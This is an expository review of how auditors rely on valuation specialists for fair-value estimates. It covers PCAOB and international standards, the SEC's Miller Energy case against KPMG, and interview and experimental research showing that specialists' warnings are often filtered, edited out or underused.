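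The PCAOB treats an outside specialist's objectivity as a matter of degree. An appraiser who once did a small job for the company may still work for the auditor, with some extra checking. If the appraiser's objectivity is low, the auditor must evaluate the work as if the company had hired the appraiser. A large audit firm may keep a list of approved specialists, but PCAOB staff point out that the partner is still responsible for assessing whether a specialist on the list suits the particular audit.

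Before these rules, hired specialists were outside the supervision that applied to the audit firm's own staff, although both did much the same job. In the SEC notice on the change, the PCAOB said it expected more uniformly rigorous practice among firms of all sizes.

### International rules

The international standards divide the subject differently, with ISA 500 covering management's experts and ISA 540 (Revised) covering estimates. Under ISA 500, the auditor evaluates the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, comes to understand the work and decides whether it is appropriate evidence, all "to the extent necessary" given how much the work matters. ISA 540 (Revised) offers the same three approaches to testing as the American standard, and its detailed requirements on methods, assumptions and data may help the auditor judge the work of a management's expert. The PCAOB requires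 the corresponding steps, so an American auditor has less room to decide that a reputable expert's report needs little examination.

Under ISA 540, how much the auditor checks an expert's work also depends on how familiar the auditor is with the expert's field. An auditor who has reviewed fifty property valuations can follow another one more easily than a first report on a drug patent. This is realistic, but an auditor who knows little about a field may be a poor judge of how much checking the work needs.

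ISA 620 covers the auditor's expert, whether employed by the audit firm or hired from outside. As in the United States, the auditor need not share the expert's skill but must evaluate whether the findings, important assumptions, methods and source data are adequate for the audit. The auditor is solely responsible for the opinion. Unless the law requires it, an auditor who issues an unmodified opinion must not mention the expert's work in the report, since readers might conclude that the expert shares the responsibility.

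International standards also provide for a quality reviewer. Under *ISQM 2*, the International Standard on Quality Management for these reviews, the reviewer acts on behalf of the firm and would usually do less work on an audit with fewer significant judgments. A large model-based estimate should therefore get more of the reviewer's attention than a simple set of accounts.

In January 2025 the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes the profession's international code of ethics, published a standard on the use of outside experts that takes effect in December 2026. Under it, an accountant may not use the work of an outside expert who lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity. In an audit, the accountant must also ask the expert about any interests in or relationships with the client. The American rules are more lenient, because they let an auditor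 use a specialist with doubtful objectivity and make up for it with extra checks. The international code binds accountants only where a country or professional body has adopted it, so the new rules' start date can vary.

### Why extra checkers add less than their number suggests

How much safer an estimate is after passing three checkers instead of one depends on what the second and third do. The figures in this part are illustrative, because nobody knows how often auditors or specialists miss material errors.

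Suppose each of three checkers misses 20% of errors. If they work independently, an error gets past all three only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If the second and third accept whatever the first has approved, 20% of errors get through, the same as with one checker.

Most arrangements probably lie between these extremes. Suppose each later checker accepts the first checker's conclusion half the time and checks properly the other half. An error the first checker missed gets past a later checker if that person defers (0.5) or checks and misses it (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), a total chance of 0.6. All three checkers then miss 0.2 × 0.6², or 7.2%, of errors, nine times the share with independent checks.

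| How often each later checker defers | Chance that an error gets past a later checker | Errors that get past all three |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 0.8% |
| A quarter of the time | 40% | 3.2% |
| Half the time | 60% | 7.2% |
| Three quarters of the time | 80% | 12.8% |
| Always | 100% | 20% |

Adding checkers is an expensive remedy. If everyone after the first still defers half the time, it takes eight people to do better than three independent ones. More skilful checkers do not help much either. If the later two missed only 10% of errors when they checked, but still deferred half the time, about 6% of errors would get through instead of 7.2%. If they kept their original skill but deferred half as often, 3.2% would get through.

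Checkers can also fail together without deferring to anyone. Suppose that 5 of every 100 errors are of a kind that nobody in the profession looks for, and that each checker independently misses 15 of the other 95. Each still misses 20% overall, but about 5.4% of errors get past all three, nearly seven times the 0.8% for fully independent checkers. Checkers could miss the same errors because they had the same training, use the same pricing service, or all test assumptions one by one.

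An audit partner is sometimes right to defer to the valuers. If the valuers miss 20% of technical errors, a partner without valuation training might miss 90% of those, so a week spent on the model would reduce the share getting through only to 18%. The partner might achieve more by spending that week on things an accountant can judge, such as whether the appraiser's report answers the question relevant to the accounts.

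The calculation also assumes that all three people look for the same errors, but in an audit they mostly divide the work. If only the engagement team tests the sales data, those data are checked once, despite the three layers of review. If each group thinks the other has examined the forecast, it may go unchecked.

### Miller Energy's Alaskan oil and gas

Miller Energy Resources, a small American company, bought oil and gas interests in Alaska for less than $5 million and recorded them at $480 million. KPMG became the company's auditor in 2011 and gave its accounts an unqualified opinion. According to the SEC (2017), the accounts grossly overstated the value of key oil and gas assets.

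A company that records an asset at almost a hundred times what it just paid needs very good evidence that every other possible buyer overlooked a bargain. The low purchase price does not by itself prove that the high fair value is wrong, because fair value assumes an orderly sale and Miller had bought the assets out of a bankruptcy, where a seller may have to accept a low price.

Most of the $480 million came from a reserve report, the petroleum engineers' estimate of the company's oil and gas reserves. Such reports often include a present value of the expected income, calculated with prices and a 10% discount rate set by disclosure rules so that investors can compare companies. This figure is not an estimate of what a buyer would pay. A buyer would use their own forecast of oil prices, would probably want a much higher return from fields that still needed heavy investment, and might pay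 very little for the less certain reserves. In its 2015 fraud case against Miller, the SEC alleged, among other things, that the company had relied on a reserve report that did not reflect fair value.

Miller also added about $110 million for fixed assets, the equipment used to produce the oil. This counted the equipment twice, because the value in the reserve report already included the income that the equipment was needed to produce.

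The engineers estimated how much oil the fields held and what income it would bring under the stated assumptions. Miller's finance staff made the judgment that mattered, that a buyer would pay that amount. An auditor at KPMG could therefore have accepted everything in the engineers' report and still rejected the $480 million. But the figure had an expert's report behind it, and it looked as if someone had already checked it because another audit firm had given an opinion on accounts that included the assets.

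The SEC found that KPMG and its engagement partner, John Riordan, had not properly assessed the risk of taking on Miller as a client or properly staffed the audit. They knew facts that should have raised serious doubts about the valuation but did not deal with them adequately, and they missed the double counting. The head of the SEC's Atlanta office said that KPMG "failed to grasp how it valued oil and gas properties". Someone with industry experience would probably have known what a reserve report is for. Catching the double counting required less expertise, since an auditor could have compared the equipment list with the facilities assumed in the reserve report.

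KPMG did this audit before the current American rules on specialists took effect. Today the auditor must consider any disclaimers or limitations in a company specialist's report and evaluate how relevant the work is to the claim in the accounts. A reserve report offered as proof of fair value should be judged not relevant enough unless someone adjusts it to reflect what buyers would assume. The older rules, as the PCAOB described them in the SEC notice, already required the auditor to understand the nature of the specialist's work.

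KPMG agreed to return all $4,675,680 of the audit fees it had received from Miller, with $558,319 in interest, and to pay a $1 million penalty. Riordan paid $25,000 and accepted a suspension from auditing public companies, with the right to apply for reinstatement after two years. Neither admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

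## How auditors and valuation specialists work together

Auditing standards describe a partner who reads the valuers' report, follows up anything that contradicts the other evidence, and then decides. Several researchers have asked auditors and valuers what they do in practice. Bauer, Estep and Griffith report in *Specialists' Evidence Evaluation and Judgments in Audits* that specialists took part in 94% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2018. The PCAOB tends to inspect riskier audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower.

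The most detailed account comes from Emily Griffith's phone interviews with 28 audit partners and managers in 2012 and 14 valuation specialists in 2015. They worked for the four largest accounting firms and three smaller national ones. The auditors averaged almost 17 years of experience. The specialists averaged almost 14 years in valuation but only half a year in auditing. Griffith asked people to start with the last job on which auditors and specialists had worked together on a Level 2 or Level 3 value, so that they would not pick their best or worst story.

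Griffith (2019), in *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values*, concluded from these interviews that auditors use specialists "to create comfort, but not insight". A specialist's memo in the file reassures the auditors, and perhaps an inspector, that someone competent has looked at the estimate. Insight would mean understanding the estimate better and sometimes changing their minds about it. Griffith found that auditors tended instead to make the specialists' work fit the auditors' existing view.

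### Who sets the scope

The audit team decides whether it needs a specialist and what the specialist will do. *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists* (Griffith and Hammersley, 2019), a preliminary working paper, uses the full set of interviews to follow this process from planning to the final file. All 28 auditors considered the type of estimate and the client, and half mentioned their firm's rules. One firm required a specialist if halving the value of a client's hard-to-value instruments would reduce its pre-tax income by more than materiality. Only 11 auditors mentioned getting a specialist's advice at this stage, though specialists are the most likely to know which estimates are hard.

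The next table gives the percentage of the auditors' descriptions in which each side did a given task. The percentages don't always add up to 100%, because the two sides sometimes shared a task and some auditors did not make clear who did it.

| Task | Specialist | Audit team | Number of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the valuation method | 93% | 2% | 54 |
| Evaluate the discount rate | 98% | 2% | 44 |
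| Evaluate comparisons with similar companies or assets | 91% | 9% | 43 |
| Evaluate the client's financial forecasts | 33% | 65% | 49 |
| Test the underlying data | 14% | 86% | 7 |
| Conclude on a single input or assumption | 88% | 12% | 17 |
| Conclude whether the figure in the accounts is materially misstated | 0% | 90% | 10 |

This division of work is based on what each side knows, but it can leave gaps like the unexamined 30% return in the impairment example. Nine auditors and three specialists described tasks that each side avoided because it believed the other was responsible.

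All but one of the 28 auditors also described filtering what passed between the specialist and the client. One partner reviewed several drafts of the client's valuation report before sending it to the specialist. A manager screened the specialist's questions before any of them went to the client. The auditors' main reason was efficiency, because clients dislike answering the same question twice and specialists charge for their time. But auditors who filter information have to guess what a specialist would find important, and they hire specialists because they cannot easily judge this themselves.

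### What happens to a caveat

Specialists often attach caveats to their work, which are points for the auditors to consider before reaching a conclusion. Of the 28 auditors, 18 mentioned them. The most common caveat was that the specialist had not tested an input because the audit team had agreed to test it. Almost as often, the specialist recommended that the client improve its process, for instance by comparing past estimates with actual outcomes. Five auditors mentioned reservations about an input that the specialist had tested, such as a growth rate that stays at 3% for five years and then jumps to 20%.

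The audit team decides how to handle each caveat a specialist raises. Some auditors followed up by checking revenue forecasts against budgets and board minutes, or by testing how much the estimate changed under a different discount rate. Others decided that the caveat was immaterial or that they had already done enough work. One manager said he sometimes persuaded specialists to leave out a point that he and the partner could accept. Several auditors suspected that specialists wrote caveats mainly to limit their own responsibility, and an auditor who believes this will take later caveats less seriously.

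The auditors' appeal to materiality is often reasonable. Specialists rarely know how large an error would matter to the accounts as a whole, and the auditors complained that they spent hours on differences that could not affect the opinion. But the specialist's memo may not show how much a valuation point matters. One partner gave the example of a specialist who arrives at a discount rate of 12% where the client used 10%, without saying how the difference affects the value. For the $714 million business, the higher rate would reduce the value to $556 million and require a write-down of $144 million. The specialist may not calculate this, and the auditor, who can judge its importance, may not know that the calculation is needed.

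### Who writes the final memo

The specialist summarises the finished work in a memo, which goes into the audit file as the record of that work. Of the 28 auditors, 24 told Griffith that audit teams edit and finalise these memos. Some of the editing is harmless or useful. Auditors make the language clearer, and where the specialist has written that the valuation side did not test the revenue forecast, they add a reference to the working paper in which the audit team tested it.

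Other edits change what a later reader will learn. One manager described editing the specialist's conclusions until they matched the team's, because the manager thought the two should not differ. Another had deleted material about the client's cost of capital because it did not match what the team had written elsewhere about the business. A third watched for remarks that hinted at a weakness in the client's internal controls. Griffith and Hammersley connect these practices with inspections, which give auditors a strong reason to keep contradictions out of the file.

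Suppose the valuer who reviews the $714 million estimate accepts the discount rate but writes that the forecast implies an unlikely return on new investment. The audit team has already documented that it finds the forecast reasonable. A manager who wants a consistent file can either reopen the forecast or delete the valuer's sentence, which takes a minute. If the manager deletes it, the valuer and the audit team will appear to agree, and the partner and the quality reviewer will have no reason to ask for the extra work that a contradiction requires.

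Specialists seldom prevent this. Seven of the 14 said they had sometimes differed with the audit team, and 13 said they ultimately left such decisions to the team. Nine described having little contact with the auditors at times, particularly towards the end of the audit, so some may never see the final memo.

Griffith explains the auditors' behaviour by two conflicting needs. Auditors sign the opinion, so they need to feel secure about work they cannot check themselves, which pushes them to trust the specialists. They also regard the audit of fair values as their own territory and want to keep control of it. She calls the result one-sided competition, because the auditors defend their territory while the specialists make little attempt to take it. In her earlier dissertation, she wrote that auditors are used to being the experts and now have to depend on other experts to remain so. In *The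 Trouble with Specialists* (2015), from the Wisconsin School of Business, she added that auditors may feel threatened by data they do not fully understand, and may unknowingly play down the specialists' role.

*Auditors* (2017), also from the Wisconsin School of Business, gives a well-known example that looks like an extreme case of this: KPMG's failed audit of the mortgage lender New Century Financial. KPMG's own specialists had documented information that contradicted the company's optimistic accounts, but the audit partner ignored their warning and allowed the company to file without fixing the problems. The case shows that specialists can document a problem and still have no effect on the audit opinion, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

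### Checking management's numbers piece by piece

In an earlier interview paper, *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (2015), Griffith, Hammersley and Kathryn Kadous studied the auditors' side and argued that auditors mostly verify management's model instead of questioning it. They attributed this to pressures on auditors and gaps in their knowledge. An auditor who verifies takes the model as given and collects support for each assumption, without asking whether a buyer would believe all the assumptions together.

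When auditors give a specialist a list of inputs, the specialist returns a conclusion on each one, and the audit team adds these to its own conclusions on the rest. A specialist may also accept any rate within a wide range, so it is up to the auditors to notice if the client has chosen the most convenient end.

Adding a specialist therefore may not change the kind of audit the team does. Ten of the 28 auditors said they sometimes relied on specialists' work without reviewing it extensively, some because they lacked the expertise and others because they thought the range around the estimate was so wide that their review would add nothing. Griffith and Hammersley also cite Kjellevold (2019), who reported from interviews in Norway that auditors and even their own specialists often struggled to understand valuations made by the client's specialists, and could miss material misstatements as a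 result.

The 2015 paper also reported that some auditors were too confident that they could audit a fair value without a specialist. A specialist in the later interviews said that the audit team handles the valuation by itself until a second reviewer objects near the end. The specialist then has to examine the estimate while the team is trying to finish the audit.

### Why the new rules might change little

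Griffith's interviews took place before the PCAOB amended its rules on specialists. The old standard on using specialists did not officially apply to valuers employed by the audit firm, although many auditors followed it for lack of anything better. Griffith and Hammersley compared the amended rules with what the interviewees had described and predicted, for three reasons, that practice would not change much.

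The amended rules do not make specialists more responsible for the outcome. Auditors are still responsible for the conclusion, so they will still decide how to handle a specialist's concerns, and the specialist still has little to lose if they decide badly. The rules also do not require auditors to learn any valuation. Auditors must now tell specialists about matters that could affect the specialists' work, but they need to understand that work to identify those matters. And no rule can remove the uncertainty in a fair value, which lets a client press for the answer it prefers. In their conclusion, the two researchers treat the last two points as the root causes.

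The researchers expected the amended rules to bring some improvement. Auditors must now state who is responsible for what, so each side might leave fewer tasks to the other. Auditors would probably also pay more attention to caveats, because the rules require them to look for limitations and disclaimers in specialists' reports. But the rules do not directly address the editing of memos, and the researchers feared that a duty to look for inconsistencies might make auditors feel more justified in removing them.

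This prediction comes from interviews, and parts of it could be too pessimistic. The rule on contradictions requires auditors to investigate them, and an inspector who finds a caveat the auditor did not explore can now cite a specific requirement. The PCAOB has since reviewed the amended rules using evidence from audits conducted under them.

### How specialists see the audit

Valuation staff at accounting firms help auditors and also prepare estimates for companies that the firm does not audit. For *How Valuation Specialists Influence Fair Value Measurements*, Barr-Pulliam, Joe and colleagues (2023) interviewed twenty specialists in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, apparently the same twenty who spoke about supporting the values their clients preferred. On average, each specialist evaluated 281 Level 3 instruments a year for auditors and prepared estimates for 195 for other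 companies. The work for other companies pays better and carries more prestige.

Money affects how the specialists treat auditors and company managers as clients. They regarded audit work as steady income with lower margins, and they were more willing to refuse an auditor outright than to refuse a manager. When managers wanted an aggressive value, specialists often gave way but wrote disclaimers and recorded that the client was responsible for the assumptions. Some insisted they would walk away from an aggressive client of either kind. The specialists also used their contact with auditors to win more valuation work, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the people whose evidence they are supposed to strengthen.

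*The Auditor-Valuation Specialist Coopetitive Alliance in the Fair Value Audit* (Barr-Pulliam, Joe and colleagues, 2020) describes a relationship that mixes cooperation with competition. Specialists complained that auditors brought them in late and did not respect their expertise. Their unit also had to justify its cost to the firm. As a result, they came to distrust the auditors and responded in ways that threatened the quality of the audit. Griffith's specialists were more compliant. This may be because the specialists in the 2020 paper worked on complex financial instruments, often outside the United States, where firms may organise their valuation staff differently. The 2020 paper also reports that a firm's structure and its policies on specialists affect how well the arrangement works.

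Late involvement came up in Griffith's interviews too. Coordination was the most common complaint in both groups, raised by 22 of the 28 auditors and 10 of the 14 specialists. One specialist described audit teams suddenly realising an item needed a valuation, and another said the rush limited how much testing specialists could do. Auditors cannot easily start earlier because they believe the PCAOB prefers them to do the riskiest work at year-end, when other audit teams want the same specialists.

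Boritz, Kochetova and colleagues (2020) interviewed 12 auditors and 22 specialists at six accounting firms for *Auditors' and Specialists' Views About the Use of Specialists During an Audit*. The specialists worked in tax, information technology and forensic accounting as well as valuation. Regulation pressured auditors to use specialists, but auditors often tried to limit their involvement. They worried that overly meticulous specialists would exceed the budget, delay the audit and annoy the client. The specialists worried that auditors kept the scope too narrow for a good audit. The two groups may well be disagreeing about the same hours of work, which specialists think are necessary and auditors have to pay for.

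Bauer and colleagues studied a less obvious problem with this arrangement. Auditors complain that specialists do not care enough about audit work and leave a memo in the file without talking to anyone. Specialists complain that auditors interfere and add to their work without talking to them. The researchers suspected that both complaints concern psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is yours and you must answer for it.

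The researchers surveyed 33 valuation specialists, just over half of them from the four largest firms, and asked each to rate their feeling of ownership from 0 to 10 for their most recent audit and for audits on which it had been higher or lower. One respondent had felt strong ownership after leading the valuation work and signing it off, because they would have been held responsible for any error. Another had felt little because the value already existed when the work began. Specialists also felt less ownership when they had little control or information, or when they compared the audit with their advisory work.

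An audit team that narrows the scope, filters the information and rewrites the memo removes much of what gives specialists a sense of ownership. If specialists then put in less effort, the auditors have more reason to think that they do not care. The survey alone cannot show that low ownership leads to worse work, but the same researchers also ran an experiment with 130 specialists. Recalling a strong sense of ownership helped them spot contradictions in the client's evidence only if the auditors did not interfere.

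### When the two sides help each other

The interviews also describe much useful cooperation. Of Griffith's 28 auditors, 24 described extensive contact with specialists at some stage, as did 11 of the 14 specialists. One partner who audited an insurer brought specialists into the planning, where they helped the team divide the investments into classes and judge the risk of each. Those risks are hard to judge later if the first division is wrong. Nine auditors said they learned from specialists, and some of the specialists whom Barr-Pulliam and colleagues interviewed in 2023 deliberately trained auditors in valuation and in how to use a specialist well.

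Auditors sometimes have information that the specialist lacks. One manager had seen specialists spend hours on research to get comfortable with a number, when the client supplied the missing data as soon as the audit team asked. The audit team can also tell whether a client sets all its estimates at the favourable end of the range, which a specialist who sees only one estimate cannot. Some auditors also read the specialists' memos carefully, and one partner told his staff to look for any assumption the specialist thought was out of range, even when the overall conclusion was clean.

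Nine of the 14 specialists described working through disagreements with the audit team until both sides agreed, so the auditors did not always impose their view. Specialists who prepared a valuation for a company sometimes enlisted its auditor to help move managers away from a value the specialists thought too aggressive.

Outside the interviews, Cannon and Bedard's study of actual audits found that auditors were more likely to propose a correction when they had used a valuation specialist. Griffith and Hammersley report that Glover, Taylor and Wu (2017) reached a similar conclusion. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that specialists only provide comfort. Part of the link may arise because teams bring in specialists for riskier estimates, which are more likely to need correcting. Specialists may also spend more of their time developing independent expectations, which reveal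 gaps from management's figures. Even so, at least some auditors on those audits took the specialists' work into account.

In the 2015 article from the Wisconsin School of Business, Griffith recommended that specialists and auditors work in the same room and attend the same training, so that auditors would feel less threatened and the two groups would overlook fewer tasks. Sharing a room would also make it harder for auditors to edit a specialist's work without discussing it with the specialist.

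### What interviews cannot establish

Griffith's dissertation, her 2019 paper, the 2015 article and the working paper with Hammersley all draw on the same 28 auditors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The two papers by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues may also have overlapping samples. The accounts of late involvement and mutual frustration are better supported because separate research teams heard them from different people.

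Contacts at the firms found Griffith's interviewees, who were experienced and willing to talk. The firms may have put forward auditors who used specialists well, in which case auditors elsewhere might edit memos more often. Because Griffith asked open questions, the figure of 24 out of 28 counts only the auditors who raised the subject, and the other four may edit memos too. It doesn't measure how many memos auditors change or how many of the changes matter.

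The auditors and specialists spoke three years apart about different audits, so nobody could compare two accounts of the same disagreement. Griffith also did not compare specialists' drafts with the memos in the files. Some of the deleted passages may have been mistakes by a specialist who did not know the client, but others may have been the best evidence that the estimate was wrong. An auditor who deleted such evidence in good faith would also describe it as a mistake.

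The effect of specialists on audit outcomes is also unclear. *Auditors' Use of In-House Specialists*, a study of PCAOB inspection data from 2006 to 2018, found that heavier use of specialists was associated with more deficiencies in the audit process but not with more restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The restatement result is mildly reassuring, but restatements don't capture errors that no one has found.

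## Whether specialists' work improves auditors' judgments

In a real audit, nobody knows exactly what the business being valued is worth, so it is impossible to tell whether the specialist's memo brought the auditor closer to the right answer. In an experiment, a researcher can write a case in which the estimate is too high, give different auditors different memos, and count how many auditors object to the estimate.

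*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) describes some studies that find auditors rely on specialists too much, without properly testing the underlying data and assumptions, and others that find auditors ignore specialists' work. An auditor can do both at once by accepting the conclusion of a specialist's memo that an estimate is "reasonable" without reading the reservations that come before it.

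### A warning that helped only some auditors

For her dissertation, Griffith ran an experiment on what auditors do with those reservations. The participants were 78 senior auditors from three of the four largest firms, who averaged 3.7 years of experience. Auditors at this level often test the assumptions behind estimates and help draft the team's conclusion.

In the case, an electronics manufacturer was testing its goodwill. It estimated that the business was worth $670 million, $80 million more than its carrying amount of $590 million, so it recorded no write-down. The audit team had tested three of the five key assumptions and the audit firm's specialist the other two. Each assumption fell within a range that its tester thought reasonable, but four were near the end that raises the value.

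| Assumption | Tested by | Near the favourable end? | Fall in value with a less favourable figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Audit team | Yes | $39.1m |
| Operating expenses | Audit team | Yes | $36.4m |
| Capital expenditure | Audit team | No | $8.9m |
| Discount rate | Specialist | Yes | $10.7m |
| Long-term growth rate | Specialist | Yes | $6.7m |

Correcting the two optimistic assumptions in the audit team's work lowers the value by $75.5 million. That is less than the $80 million margin, so a team that corrected only those two would still narrowly pass the client. Correcting the two in the specialist's work lowers the value by $17.4 million. Combining both sets of corrections lowers it by $92.9 million and leads to a write-down. An audit partner and a senior manager who reviewed the case for Griffith considered the pattern a strong sign of management bias.

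Half of the auditors received a specialist's memo with an extra one-sentence caveat that the discount rate and the growth rate were both at the aggressive end of the specialist's ranges. The other half received the memo without the caveat but could have worked this out from the rest of it. Each auditor decided whether to recommend that the client change its value, then rated the expertise and objectivity of whoever had prepared the client's valuation. Griffith split the auditors at the median of these ratings into those with less trust in the preparer and those with more.

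| | Less trust, no caveat | Less trust, caveat | More trust, no caveat | More trust, caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences the auditor drew from the evidence | 0.88 | 1.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Valid concerns the auditor listed | 2.86 | 3.28 | 2.40 | 1.62 |
| How likely the value is to be fair (0 to 10) | 5.53 | 4.55 | 6.12 | 7.00 |
| Share who would recommend an adjustment | 39% | 55% | 22% | 13% |

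Among auditors who trusted the preparer less, those with the caveat drew almost twice as many inferences from the evidence as those without it, and thought the value less likely to be fair. The caveat did not help auditors who trusted the preparer more. They did slightly worse with it on all four measures, though with about twenty auditors in each group this may be chance.

Griffith argues that combining the evidence on five assumptions is hard, so an auditor needs both help and a reason to make the effort. The caveat helps because the specialist has already worked out which way the two rates lean, and doubt about the preparer gives the auditor the reason. An auditor without that doubt looks no further after seeing that the specialist called both rates reasonable.

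The evidence for this is stronger for auditors' thinking than for their actions. Among the less trusting auditors, 55% of those with the caveat would have recommended an adjustment, compared with 39% of those without it. In a group of twenty, that is a difference of about three people. If the caveat had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in six. Doubt about the preparer explains more of the adjustments than the caveat does.

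Griffith also could not assign trust at random. She told some auditors that the client's own staff had prepared the valuation and others that an outside firm had, expecting this to produce different levels of trust, but the trust ratings overlapped widely. When she analysed the results by type of preparer instead of by trust rating, the predicted pattern held for inferences and valid concerns but not for fairness ratings or recommended adjustments. Something else about the less trusting auditors could therefore explain part of their behaviour, although she found no link between auditors' trust ratings and their experience or effort.

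The auditors also rated how biased the estimate was, and all four groups gave it about 6 out of 10. The trusting auditors noticed the bias about as much as the others but were less likely to act on it. Even in the most critical group, 45% would have accepted the figure.

In another comparison, 43% of auditors recommended changing a valuation prepared by an outside firm, but only 22% recommended changing one prepared by the client's staff, even though they found the two about equally reasonable. The difference was marginally significant. Griffith suggested that auditors may find it less awkward to blame an outsider than to tell a client's employees that they are wrong.

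Griffith (2018), in *When Do Auditors Use Specialists' Work to Improve Problem Representations*, reported two experiments on the same idea, one of which appears to have grown out of the dissertation experiment. She calls the specialist's remark a relational cue because it shows how the assumptions fit together. In both experiments, the cue helped auditors understand a biased estimate and judge it better, but only when they had a reason to use it. That reason could be low confidence in the client's preparer or engagement risk, the risk that an audit will cause trouble for the accounting firm.

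Writing for the Wisconsin School of Business, Griffith pointed out that firms bring in specialists to find things auditors may miss, whatever the level of risk. Auditors who use a specialist's warnings only for clients they already worry about get the least help with clients whose problems they do not suspect.

### Mindset, numbers and status

Audit firms cannot make every client look suspicious, so some researchers have looked for other ways to get auditors to think harder. Griffith, Hammersley, Kadous and Young (2015) studied the deliberative mindset, in which someone is still weighing the arguments for and against a choice. In the opposite mindset, someone is carrying out a decision already made, much like an auditor collecting support for management's model piece by piece. The researchers found that auditors in a deliberative mindset were better at recognising an unreasonable estimate.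 This suggests that Griffith's trusting auditors did not make the effort partly out of habit, and that a firm could encourage that effort without a warning sign.

Joe, Vandervelde and Wu (2017) found that auditors are drawn to numerical evidence. Numbers give them something definite to check, but checking takes time that could have gone into judging the assumptions behind the numbers. In the impairment example, the company may support its 10% discount rate with a long table of similar companies, while the 30% return on new investment appears nowhere in the spreadsheet. An auditor drawn to numbers would spend time checking the table rather than questioning the 30% return.

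The specialist's status also affects how auditors use the work. In *Does Status Equal Substance?*, Gold, Kadous and Leiby found that when specialists disagreed with the client, auditors relied more on those with high status because they saw them as more influential and therefore as strong allies against the client. The auditors seemed to know that they were relying on influence rather than competence, the quality that auditing standards tell them to assess.

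The auditors did not rely more on a high-status specialist who had done poor work and agreed with the client. In a second experiment, they found a high-status specialist less credible than a moderate-status one when both had done equally poor work. Status seems to matter most when the auditor is about to argue with the client. Interviews with auditors and specialists suggest that doubts about an estimate are often dropped during this argument.

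Auditors' own knowledge of fair values may change what they plan to do with a specialist's figures. In *Management Engaged vs. Employed Valuation Specialist*, 68 auditors from four firms, most of them seniors, planned the audit of a conglomerate with a $500 million investment portfolio. The portfolio included collateralized debt obligations (securities backed by pools of loans), whose market had dried up. Some auditors learned that one of the company's managers had valued the securities. Others learned that an outside valuation firm had valued them, and that one of the firm's directors was a former finance executive at the company.

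The participants rated how likely they were to carry out each of sixteen audit procedures. Some of these confirm parts of the company's model, and others evaluate whether the model and its assumptions make sense. When the outside firm had done the valuation, auditors with more fair-value expertise favored the evaluating procedures more than those with less did. The less expert auditors may have reasoned that an outside expert is independent and that the expert's work needs only a light check, although this expert had an obvious tie to the client.

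The result is suggestive but fragile. The researchers measured expertise by auditors' own reports of their experience and knowledge, so they could not assign it at random, and their model explained only 12% of the differences between auditors. One group that dealt with the outside firm had also seen this kind of problem about 15 times on average, compared with fewer than two for the other groups, and the researchers ran extra analyses on this imbalance. They also measured what auditors planned to do, which does not guarantee that anyone would find the error.

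### What a jury rewards

An audit firm has a reason to use specialists even if they do not change its auditors' judgments. If an estimate turns out to be wrong and investors sue, a jury may have to decide whether the auditor was negligent. *When does utilizing valuation specialists reduce auditors' litigation risk?*, a summary for practitioners, describes experiments by Brown and co-authors (2019) in which participants acted as jurors.

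In one experiment, jurors were less likely to find auditors negligent over an aggressive estimate if the auditors had consulted a valuation specialist. Consulting one did not have a similar effect when the estimate was less aggressive. In a second experiment, jurors were less likely to find negligence if the specialist came from outside the audit firm, because they thought an outsider was more independent of the client. Auditors who had first used a specialist on their own staff got the same benefit by having an outsider review that specialist's work.

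The jurors' view of independence does not match the American rules, which limit ties to the company more strictly for the audit firm's own staff than for outside specialists. An outside specialist who reassures a jury could therefore be less independent of the company than a specialist on the audit firm's staff.

Auditors have the strongest incentive to hire a specialist for aggressive estimates, which is sensible because those most need checking. But the jurors gave credit for consulting a specialist, and a firm can do that without taking the advice. A memo whose warnings the auditor ignored would probably do more harm than good in court. This gives auditors a reason to take the warnings seriously, but also a reason to keep them out of the memo, as some of the auditors Griffith interviewed admitted doing.

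### When specialists go to the riskiest audits

Studies of real audits avoid the artificial setting, but simple comparisons between audits with and without specialists can mislead because audit firms send specialists where the estimates are hardest. Audits with specialists may therefore go wrong more often, even if a specialist halves the chance of a bad result in both hard and easy audits.

| | Bad results, hard audits | Bad results, easy audits | Bad results, all audits |
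|---|---|---|---|
| With a specialist | 80 of 800 (10%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 82 of 900 (9.1%) |
| Without a specialist | 40 of 200 (20%) | 36 of 900 (4%) | 76 of 1,100 (6.9%) |

The last column makes specialists look harmful, although they halved the failure rate for every kind of audit. A researcher who can tell hard audits from easy ones can avoid this by comparing audits with and without specialists separately for each kind. In practice, the records contain the client's size and the type of estimate but not the partner's sense that this year's forecast looks odd, so some of the distortion always remains.

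*Auditors' Use of In-House Specialists* studies PCAOB inspection data. An earlier account of the same research, Minutti-Meza's *The determinants and consequences of auditors' use of in-house specialists*, reports that the share of audits using in-house specialists at the large international networks of audit firms rose from 50% to 90% between 2006 and 2018. By the end of that period, few of these audits had no specialist, which left little to compare, so the amount of specialist work became a more useful measure than whether an audit used a specialist at all.

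The researchers first found that auditors use specialists most when clients are larger and estimates are more complex. More problems are to be expected in these audits, so it is not surprising that heavier specialist use came with more process deficiencies. Neither restatements nor discretionary accruals showed a link with specialist use. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that neither cash flows nor the normal course of business explains, and researchers use them as a rough sign of manipulation.

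These results have at least two possible explanations. Specialists may create problems, since auditors have to scope, review and document another group's work, and an inspector can find fault at each step. Or auditors may have used specialists more on audits that were bound to attract more criticism. If so, the restatement result is more favourable to specialists than it looks, because their help may have kept riskier audits from having more restatements than the others. The researchers conclude that high specialist use brings some additional risk of process deficiencies, but they report associations, and their data cannot rule out the second explanation.

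Companies whose auditors used more specialists were more likely to write down goodwill. This could mean that specialists made auditors tougher, but specialists also go to the clients whose goodwill is most doubtful. The study suggests that auditors use specialists more effectively when a company's board has accounting expertise. A board member who understands the estimate may be harder for management to persuade and more willing to hear an auditor's objection.

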